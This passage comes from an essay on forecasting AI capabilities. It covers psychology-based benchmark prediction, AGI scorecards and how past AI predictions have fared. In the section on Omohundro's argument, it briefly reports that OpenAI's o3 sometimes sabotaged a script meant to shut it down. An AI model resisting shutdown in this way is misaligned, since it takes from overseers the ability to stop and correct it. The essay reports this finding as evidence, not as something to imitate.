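The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The first row comes from the *Nature* version and the other two from the 2025 version. The figures for the demand ratings are almost identical in the two versions.

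On familiar benchmarks, the psychological scales don't help someone who only wants to know which questions a model will get right, because the fine-tuned model ranks the questions just as well. The scales become useful on out-of-distribution questions, because a demand such as logical reasoning can appear in a benchmark that looks nothing like the old ones. By contrast, the embeddings had an AUROC of about 0.40 for GPT-4o on new benchmarks, so they ranked its successes below its failures more often than not. Words that had been associated with success on the old benchmarks now predicted failure.

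Predictions based on the ratings were also closer to the actual success rates. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. This accuracy matters to someone deciding whether a system is reliable enough to use.

But the ratings work less well for *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On new benchmarks, the ratings' AUROC for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, was 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the fine-tuned model. For OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the ratings scored 0.71 and the fine-tuned model 0.70. Zhou and colleagues think the collection had too few very difficult questions to show where the stronger models fail. That is plausible, and harder questions might restore the ratings' advantage. But today's leading models also reason before answering, so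 0.71 is probably a better guide than the average of 0.75 to how well the present scales would predict their performance.

### How much of the prediction comes from psychology

Atypicality, volume and unguessability aren't mental abilities. A model may get a familiar question right because it memorised the answer, or a multiple-choice question right because it guessed. Volume matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, although none of them requires better arithmetic. Volume is also close to METR's measure of difficulty, since volume is proportional to the logarithm of the time a person needs.

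Zhou and colleagues ran the random forest with and without these three ratings, and also tried some simpler descriptions of the questions.

| Information about each question | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Mental abilities and knowledge only | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
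| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |

Most of the predictive power remains without the three ratings, but they also predict surprisingly well by themselves. Success on these benchmarks therefore depends in large part on something the benchmarks don't claim to measure.

The overall difficulty rating is a more serious challenge. Zhou and colleagues got it by asking GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, predictions based on this rating alone closed four-fifths of the gap between chance and the result for all 19 ratings, and they did about as well as the fine-tuned model. A forecaster could therefore get most of the benefit without separating any abilities. The full set adds about 0.05, a real but modest improvement, and an explanation of why a model fails.

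Bloom's taxonomy, a theory of human thinking that teachers use to sort learning goals into levels from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, predicted worse than the single difficulty rating. So the improvement comes from this particular set of scales. These draw on research on animals and AI as well as human psychology, and they leave out human abilities that their designers thought would reveal little about machines.

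Another concern is that GPT-4o, which rated the questions, was also one of the 15 models and the easiest to predict. It may have rated questions as hard when it couldn't answer them. To check, Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3. The results were similar, with an AUROC of 0.74 on new benchmarks, and GPT-4o was still the easiest to predict. This largely answers the concern about self-rating, although both sets of ratings came from language models.

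The evidence is weakest for mind modelling. Only about 300 questions tested it as a leading demand, and it contributed less to the random forest's predictions than any other scale. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, most of which hardly test social understanding. The result therefore can't show whether ratings of social demands would predict how well an AI interviewer responds to a frightened patient, the kind of task where a psychologist's advice would be most valuable.

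### From a profile to a forecast

All these predictions are about models that already exist. To predict how a new model will do, someone first has to run it on the rated questions. The method can help a hospital decide which existing model to try on a new kind of question, but it can't be used to predict what models will be able to do in 2030.

A forecaster could plot each ability over time and extend the lines. Zhou and colleagues plotted abilities against model size and found that, in both families they examined, the largest model was only slightly better than the second-largest. Someone extending those curves would have expected slow progress, but reasoning models did much better on several scales, including logical reasoning and, to the researchers' surprise, mind modelling. Even a fairly small model trained to imitate a reasoning model showed the gain. Separate curves for each ability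 would show more clearly what had changed, but like other trends, they could miss the effect of a new training method.

The profile would still help with tasks that have no trend of their own. If a forecaster knew that a new task required level 5 in logical reasoning and little else, they could use the trend in logical reasoning to estimate when a model might manage it. Such trends could substitute for Erdil's missing curves, provided that the task really is a combination of demands that models have already met elsewhere. Forecasters could test this idea by rating the tasks in a new benchmark, predicting future models' scores from the trends in their abilities, and comparing the results with those of a simple extrapolation of overall scores.

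*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), a paper by an outside team, used ratings on 16 of the scales to choose a small but varied sample of questions from a benchmark, then estimated a model's full score from its answers to the sample. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, a 2% sample gave estimates that were off by 2.9% on average. This makes testing cheaper and shows that the scales are useful outside the original study. But the model still has to answer some of the benchmark's questions, so the method estimates a present score rather than a future one.

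These results are harder to extend to jobs, because the scales apply only to text and few tasks in the collection require a system to interact with anyone or change its plan. For instance, what the psychiatric agent should ask next depends on what the patient has just said, so rating the first question wouldn't show whether the agent would notice a contradiction half an hour later.

### Two scorecards for general intelligence

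Other researchers use psychology to measure how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

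They would test an AI system on each faculty with questions that aren't public, so it can't have seen the answers. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The system's profile would then show what percentage of people it beats on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues think a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten abilities will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. This forecast could be wrong, because they also warn that some aspects of human cognition may well be irrelevant to machines. Machines may also have abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues try to allow for these differences by testing only what a system achieves, whatever mechanism it uses, but they still base the list of things to achieve on what people can do.

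The proposal from Burnell and colleagues has no results yet, and its benchmarks are incomplete. They say that existing tests have large gaps in their coverage of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and that tests of cognitive faculties can't replace trials of a system in the work it will do.

Requiring a machine to match the median person on every faculty is also a stricter test than it seems. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. The true figure is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but most people would still fall short on at least one faculty. A machine could fail this test and still be as versatile as many of the people it competes with for work.

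In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their tests on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy of mental abilities that psychologists derived from decades of human test results. The paper scores AI models in ten areas drawn from the theory, including knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

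The total is a poor basis for a forecast. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, so a straight line through their scores would reach 100% in early 2029. But GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so further progress there can't raise the total. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so there is no trend in memory to extend. Whether the line continues depends on whether developers solve a problem on which this test had recorded no progress. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total, since a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia.

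Burnell and colleagues cite this work among efforts that don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare machines robustly with people. The objection about breadth is partly a dispute over which abilities to include, and psychologists haven't settled it. Hendrycks and colleagues give working memory and speed a tenth of the score each, while Zhou and colleagues left both out because they thought them uninformative about AI. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed but don't count it as a faculty, since it also depends on hardware and the network connection.

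### Whether a human test measures the same ability in a machine

All three projects depend on construct validity, because a profile is misleading if its scores don't measure the abilities they are named after. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in many of the benchmarks they rated. One set of civil-service exam questions was supposed to test logical reasoning but also depended considerably on most of the other abilities, so a model could fail it for lack of knowledge and appear to reason badly. Three benchmarks for reasoning about time had a different problem. Their questions covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they couldn't distinguish a moderately good model from a very good one.

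Some critics doubt that a human test, even with better questions, can be valid for a machine without new evidence. Tom Sühr and colleagues argued in 2025 that psychologists calibrate their tests on people, so a language model's score on one has no established meaning. In people, for example, a large vocabulary is a fairly good sign of general mental ability, partly because people who learn easily pick up more words. A language model has a huge vocabulary because it has processed a huge amount of text, so the same score doesn't justify the same prediction about what else it can do.

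Abilities may also be grouped differently in machines. Psychologists infer human abilities largely from which test scores rise and fall together across people. Researchers who applied similar statistics to language models got different results. Zhou and colleagues describe one study, led by Burnell, that found three factors, which the researchers interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Another, by Ilić and Gignac, found a single general factor. Such patterns are stable in people because the human population changes slowly, but they may not last in AI models, whose population changes every few months.

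Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the scales in advance and measuring each model separately. A model's profile therefore doesn't change when a competitor appears, but this doesn't show that "logical reasoning" is one ability inside a machine. Two questions could both be rated 4 for logic and still require quite different things of a language model.

The critics' objection is strongest against a score based only on a resemblance to human psychology. If a scale predicts how well machines do on new tasks, a forecaster can accept it without believing that machines think like people. The demand ratings have predicted success on new benchmarks, though only slightly better than a single rating of difficulty did. No one has yet tested Burnell's ten faculties or Hendrycks's ten areas in this way, so their profiles are better for describing what a system lacks than for predicting what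 it will do next.

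## How forecasters with different knowledge have fared

If knowledge of human minds improves AI forecasts, people with that knowledge should have a better record than people without it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but several researchers have checked old predictions about AI. Armstrong and colleagues' 2014 paper is the most detailed study. It combines a database of predictions that gave dates with close studies of five famous predictions.

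### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The database came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched online for predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala converted each of these into a single median date. Dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The dates showed no sign of converging over the years, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like the ones still open.

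*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. The 2014 paper repeats this finding and gives a spread of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. If this finding were right, working in AI would not seem to help a forecaster predict when human-level AI will arrive.

The finding rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had made their prediction, and 62 of its entries were "expert authority", which matches the number of experts in the original comparison. That label seems to have meant that a prediction relied on an expert's judgement without further reasons, so an AI researcher who did give reasons counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and the roboticist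 Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

Grace's research project later sorted the predictions by each forecaster's occupation. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the cleaned version, which has 65 predictions after duplicates and other doubtful entries were removed. The first two columns of figures below come from a new breakdown Armstrong made for Grace. The last column gives the median date by which each group thought human-level AI was more likely than not, counting only predictions made since 2000.

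| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in over 75 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ, although the medians for futurists and for everyone else are each based on only six people. Self-selection probably explains part of the difference. Someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to work on it, and someone with a startling view has more reason to publish it. AI Impacts found that predicted dates in surveys were roughly ten years later than those in public statements by similar people.

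None of this shows which group predicts best. Even a correct comparison of spreads couldn't show this, because two groups can be equally scattered around different dates. Most of the predicted dates are also in the future, so nobody can check them yet. The oldest predictions are easier to check, and AI researchers did badly on those. Seven of them made predictions before 2000, and their median predicted date was 1988. The database can't show whether psychologists, neuroscientists or philosophers would have done better, because it doesn't separate them from other people.

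### Why experts get so little practice

Armstrong and colleagues expected poor results before they looked at the data, based on the same research by James Shanteau that Sotala used in his argument about superintelligence. Shanteau found that experts do better when they get quick feedback, the task repeats, they can break it into parts, and they agree about what they are looking at. Forecasting the date of human-level AI has almost none of these features, and its one clear advantage is that everyone expects errors. The event will happen once at most, so nobody can predict it, see the result and try again.

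People who study minds are in the same position. A neuroscientist gets feedback from experiments on brains, and a clinical psychologist may get some from patients, but neither learns from it how long engineers take to build something. Their knowledge might give them a good premise for a forecast without making them better at estimating a date from it.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend breaking the problem into parts and having experts design a simple model to produce the forecast. Cotra's biological anchors are a later example. Because she wrote down each input, critics could trace most of the apparent error in her date to one of them, algorithmic progress, which they couldn't have done if she had arrived at the date by intuition.

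### The Dartmouth organisers

The 1955 proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth project on artificial intelligence asked for ten people to spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think nobody at the time had better credentials than the four men who proposed it. Nathaniel Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer, Claude Shannon had founded information theory, and John McCarthy had worked on the mathematics of thought. Marvin Minsky held a Harvard fellowship in mathematics and neurology, so the group had some knowledge of the brain.

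The organisers were still far too optimistic. Armstrong and colleagues put this down partly to Moravec's paradox, which nobody had yet noticed. Computers were already doing calculations that only very able people could do, so it was natural to suppose that ordinary English would be easier. The organisers also understood concepts such as "abstraction" informally and could capture a little of this understanding in a formal model, and they seem to have assumed that they would be able to formalise the rest.

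How badly the organisers did depends on what counts as their prediction. The proposal promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems. A lenient judge could count the Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to the workshop and that went on to prove 38 of 52 theorems from a classic work of mathematical logic. Armstrong and colleagues instead asked whether machines could do the tasks on the proposal's list. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1*, an earlier version of their analysis, suggested comparing the plan with other ambitious research projects, such as Japan's failed Fifth Generation computer programme. People who write such plans tend to fit their estimates to the deadline and budget. On that view, the organisers' optimism may have had more to do with applying for money than with what they knew about minds or machines.

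Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no one had fully accomplished any of the tasks proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Since then, machines have come to use language fluently and solve many problems that once required people. The workshop's organisers were wrong about the timing by decades. They also expected researchers to succeed by describing each feature of intelligence precisely, but the systems that eventually used language well had learned from examples.

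### What Dreyfus predicted in 1965

The RAND Corporation hired Hubert Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's research, and he wrote a report attacking AI. According to Brey (2001), Newell and Simon criticised the report vigorously, and RAND released it over their objections.

In 1957, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Dreyfus (1965) replied in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the chess program built by Simon's team had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. He saw the same pattern across AI, with early success leading to bold claims and then to unexpected difficulties.

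He also made forecasts of his own. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and said how far digital computers could go in each.

| Area | His examples | His forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, mazes | Success | Success |
| Simple formal problems | Draughts, basic logic | Success | Success |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go | Little progress without human help | Computers beat leading players at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 |
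| Informal activity | Riddles, real translation, recognising distorted patterns | Failure | Slow progress for decades, then rapid progress |

Dreyfus was a much better guide to the near future than Simon, whose ten-year forecasts all failed. He was also right that a chess player who could leave the detailed calculation to a machine would be formidable. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won a tournament that was open to grandmasters with computers. But he also wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and the program Mac Hack beat him in 1967.

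His larger mistake was to treat the difficulties of his time as a limit. Armstrong and colleagues quote him as saying that the boundary "may be near", but in his report he wrote more boldly that current difficulties suggest "the boundary is near". He thought that major progress in the last two areas would have to wait for a completely different kind of computer, and the only example he could name was the human brain. He approved of Shannon's suggestion that such a computer might work with patterns and vague similarities. This reasonably describes a neural network, but neural networks run on ordinary digital computers.

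In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could cite computer chess, rough but understandable translation, and IBM's quiz-playing Watson against Dreyfus. The case against the limit he proposed is stronger now that language models can handle most of the language tasks he listed. His explanation of why the programs of 1965 had stalled has held up better. Armstrong and colleagues rated his report highly because he was often right for the right reasons, and his interest in how people deal with ambiguity probably helped him find those reasons. But that interest also led him to conclude that a machine could not handle ambiguity without handling it the way humans do.

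### Predictions drawn from Searle and Omohundro

John Searle's Chinese room puts no limit on what a machine can do, so Armstrong and colleagues took their predictions from other intuitions in his 1980 paper:

1. Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help people design better AI.
2. Researchers who attribute understanding to programs that manipulate labelled symbols are mistaken, and their approach will not succeed.
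3. Other things being equal, a team that builds a machine from brain-like parts is more likely to pass the Turing test than a team that programs a standard computer.

They judged the first two predictions correct and the third too early to call. Their evidence was that AI researchers had moved away from symbolic programs. That shift supports the second prediction but not the first, because the methods that replaced symbolic programs came mainly from statistics, learning algorithms and faster computers. The designers of those methods do not seem to have needed any philosophical discovery about meaning.

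The third prediction looks worse than it did in 2014, because the language model that Jones and Bergen's interrogators most often took for the human in 2025 runs on standard chips. Such models are neural networks, which have a loose connection with the brain, but Searle argued that running a program isn't enough, and a simulated network is a program. His supporters could reply that no well-funded team has tried to build a rival from brain-like parts, so the two approaches haven't been compared on equal terms. Armstrong and colleagues are as responsible for these predictions as Searle is, so the predictions are weak evidence about how well he forecasts.

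In their last case, Armstrong and colleagues used facts about people to test a claim about AI. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and improve their own reasoning, because doing so would help them achieve it. Armstrong's team pointed out that many people don't behave like this, since some turn down powerful careers and some avoid becoming more rational. They concluded that an AI could develop such drives but that Omohundro had not shown it was likely to. The weaker claim has held up. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, although this may have been a side effect of training models to finish their tasks.

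### Kurzweil's scores

Ray Kurzweil made more forecasts that can be checked. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he began studying rates of technological change because he saw technology businesses fail through bad timing.

Armstrong and colleagues divided Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers made 531 assessments and could count a prediction as correct if it had come true by 2011. Armstrong later organised a similar exercise for 2019, in which 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

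| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Impossible to decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

For 2009, 42% of the assessments of Kurzweil's predictions were favourable. Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive because many of the predictions were so specific that a random guess would nearly always be wrong. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that another group of volunteers was harsher, rating 30% of the predictions true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. In his own reviews, Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

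Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model deserves more trust than his judgement. They tested the model by imagining small changes to history. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns covers the evolution of life as well as technology, but an asteroid or a worse plague could easily have changed the dates of those developments, so the law is implausible. It is much harder to think of a small change that would have stopped computers from improving exponentially, and Kurzweil did best when he relied on that trend.

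The results for 2019 make his record look weaker than it did in 2014. Every volunteer who assessed his predictions of three-dimensional phone calls and fully convincing virtual touch called them false. Some of the predictions were also about people. He expected many to often prefer virtual sex even when a partner was nearby, but nobody built the technology he described, so the result doesn't show whether he misjudged them.

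In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. Language models have since passed five-minute versions, and few people would now call the date absurd. But the bet requires interviews that last for hours, so Kurzweil could still lose.

### Hofstadter on chess and translation

The philosophers Dreyfus and Searle wrote about machines in passing or from outside AI research. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who supervised Melanie Mitchell's doctorate, has spent his career trying to build computer models of human thought. Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he offered ten questions and speculations about AI.

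Hofstadter predicted that no chess program would ever be able to beat every human player. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* notes that a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 proved Hofstadter wrong.

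The computer scientist Ernest Davis had already called Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved a year earlier, when Deep Blue was beating almost everyone but lost its first match with Kasparov. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* noted that the machine could not work out whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Yet Davis thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Kasparov's win no longer supported this view after he lost the rematch. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and argued that the ability to abstract would still matter elsewhere. That is true, but it only supports Hofstadter's account of human thought, and his forecast was still wrong.

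Hofstadter told a reporter in 1996, "My God, I used to think chess required thought", and added that he now realised it didn't. He later asked what Deep Blue's victory could teach anyone about how people play, and Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him dismissing the victory with "so what?" That is a fair question for someone studying people, but a forecaster who decides after each success that the task never needed intelligence will not learn much about what machines can do next.

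Another of his ten speculations has held up much better. He doubted that a thinking computer would be able to add fast, even though its hardware could. He thought it would treat 2 as a concept with many associations, as people do, and so might be slow and make mistakes. Early language models fitted this description well. They could discuss arithmetic fluently but still get long sums wrong, even though they ran on chips that did billions of exact calculations a second. Thinking about how minds represent numbers gave him an insight that he would not have got from a graph of computing speed.

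In a 2018 essay on Google Translate, Douglas Hofstadter wrote that machines would translate novels and jokes admirably only when they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people. He believed and hoped that this was extremely far away. In the summer of 2023 he told a podcast interviewer that the speed of progress had caught him completely off guard. He described the collapse of some of his core beliefs as traumatic and thought that machines might soon eclipse people. Yet that same summer he criticised an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice. He has admitted that his earlier timing was wrong, but nobody yet knows whether his new expectation is any better.

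### Chomsky on language models

In March 2023 the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published "The False Promise of ChatGPT" in the *New York Times*. They argued that language models differ profoundly from people in how they reason and use language, and that these differences leave the models with permanent defects.

One of their examples was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people can't reason with John. They wrote that a language model might well take it to mean that John won't talk to anyone, because models work from word patterns without a grasp of grammar. Readers who tried the sentence on ChatGPT reported that it gave the right meaning. The essay says only that models "may well" get it wrong, so one correct answer doesn't refute the claim. However, models now interpret such sentences reliably.

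Another claim followed more directly from Chomsky's theory that children are born with a capacity for language that lets them learn only certain kinds of grammar. The essay says that language models have no such restriction and learn humanly impossible languages just as easily as possible ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on altered versions of English. Some versions scrambled the word order, and others put a grammatical marker a fixed number of words after the verb, which no human language requires. The models learned these versions less well than ordinary English. Researchers still dispute how far the result applies to other languages, but "just as easily" looks too strong.

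Chomsky and his co-authors did better when they warned in their essay that such systems would produce both truths and falsehoods. Language models still invent facts, though less often than in 2023. Mitchell's finding that models often solve grid puzzles with unintended rules also supports the claim that they reason differently from people. Chomsky and his co-authors went wrong mainly when they concluded from that difference that models couldn't do particular things.

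The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt made one of the best early predictions about AI. He invented the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, and presented it to the press in 1958. The *New York Times* reported that later versions would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech from one language into another. Neural networks now do all of this. Rosenblatt's ideas about how brains learn led him to the right kind of machine when most of the field was about to turn to symbolic AI. But the report didn't say when these abilities would arrive, and they took more than half a century.

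### Panels of experts and superforecasters

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with famous predictions by asking many people the same questions in advance. Forecasts of AI test scores collected this way have mostly been too low. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest in which skilled forecasters predicted how well AI would score on a set of competition mathematics problems in June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the best model scored 50%.

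The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other risks. By 2025 it could check four of the AI questions. Three were about scores on well-known tests, and the fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts. For Olympiad gold by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped here, although both groups were badly surprised. Across all the tournament's subjects, neither group was clearly more accurate.

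In the laboratory trial described earlier, by contrast, superforecasters came closer than virologists to predicting how few beginners would succeed with help from AI. The superforecasters gave lower figures than the specialists in both cases, but on the mathematics tests the low figures were wrong. A general caution about dramatic claims could explain both results, even if neither group understood the question better than the other.

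The Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters. It asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a collection of very difficult programming problems on which models without outside tools had scored zero in mid-2025. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026, but a model has already reached 33% on one set of the problems. Different sets may not be equally hard, so the comparison is rough. The Institute nevertheless concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

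Experts and superforecasters give similar dates for AGI. In a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The underestimates on benchmarks are a reason to suspect that these dates are too late, but not a strong one. A forecaster can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right about how much progress is needed to get from passing tests to doing every job well.

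### Why famous cases can't replace a comparison

No one appears to have published a study comparing the accuracy of AI forecasters by their training in psychology, neuroscience or philosophy. Individual records can't fill this gap, partly because people remember predictions selectively. Simon's forecasts are famous because they failed badly, and Dreyfus's because he attacked a confident field and was largely right about its near future. Few people remember a psychologist whose sensible forecast in 1965 caused no argument. One could cite Rosenblatt to argue that people who study the mind forecast well, or Hofstadter on chess to argue the opposite.

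A single success is also weak evidence of skill. For most of the period between 1956 and 2012, a person who answered "not soon" to every question about human-level AI would have looked wise, whatever they knew. Dreyfus did more: he gave reasons and said which tasks would be difficult. But a researcher could distinguish his insight from habitual doubt only by checking his answers to many questions, including some where the doubtful answer was wrong.

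Forecasters also differ in temperament, which makes the effect of their knowledge hard to isolate. Hofstadter openly hoped that machines would not match human thought soon, while Kurzweil looks forward to merging with them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed the political forecasts of 284 specialists over many years and found that how they thought mattered more than what they had studied. Those who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one theory. If the same is true of AI, an open-minded philosopher and an open-minded engineer may make more similar forecasts than two philosophers who differ in how open-minded they are.

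It is also hard to separate the effect of the forecasters' knowledge from that of their methods. Kurzweil extrapolated trends, while Dreyfus and Chomsky argued from theories of language and thought. If Kurzweil turned out to be more accurate, that might be because he knew computing or because he relied on trends, which a psychologist could also have done. The three men also seldom answered the same question. Kurzweil predicted when things would happen, whereas Chomsky described defects without giving a date for checking whether they had been fixed.

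An experiment could test whether learning about human minds improves forecasts of AI capabilities. In forecasting tournaments run by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others, the organisers gave randomly chosen participants about an hour of training in reasoning with probabilities, which improved their accuracy by roughly 10%. Researchers could similarly assign some forecasters at random to a short course on how people perceive, learn and solve problems, and others to an equally long course on machine learning. Both groups would then forecast the same benchmark scores, failures on unfamiliar tasks and changes in real work. A short course teaches much less than a career in psychology, so a poor result wouldn't rule out an advantage for specialists. Researchers could also compare those specialists with engineers who had equally good forecasting records on questions unrelated to AI.
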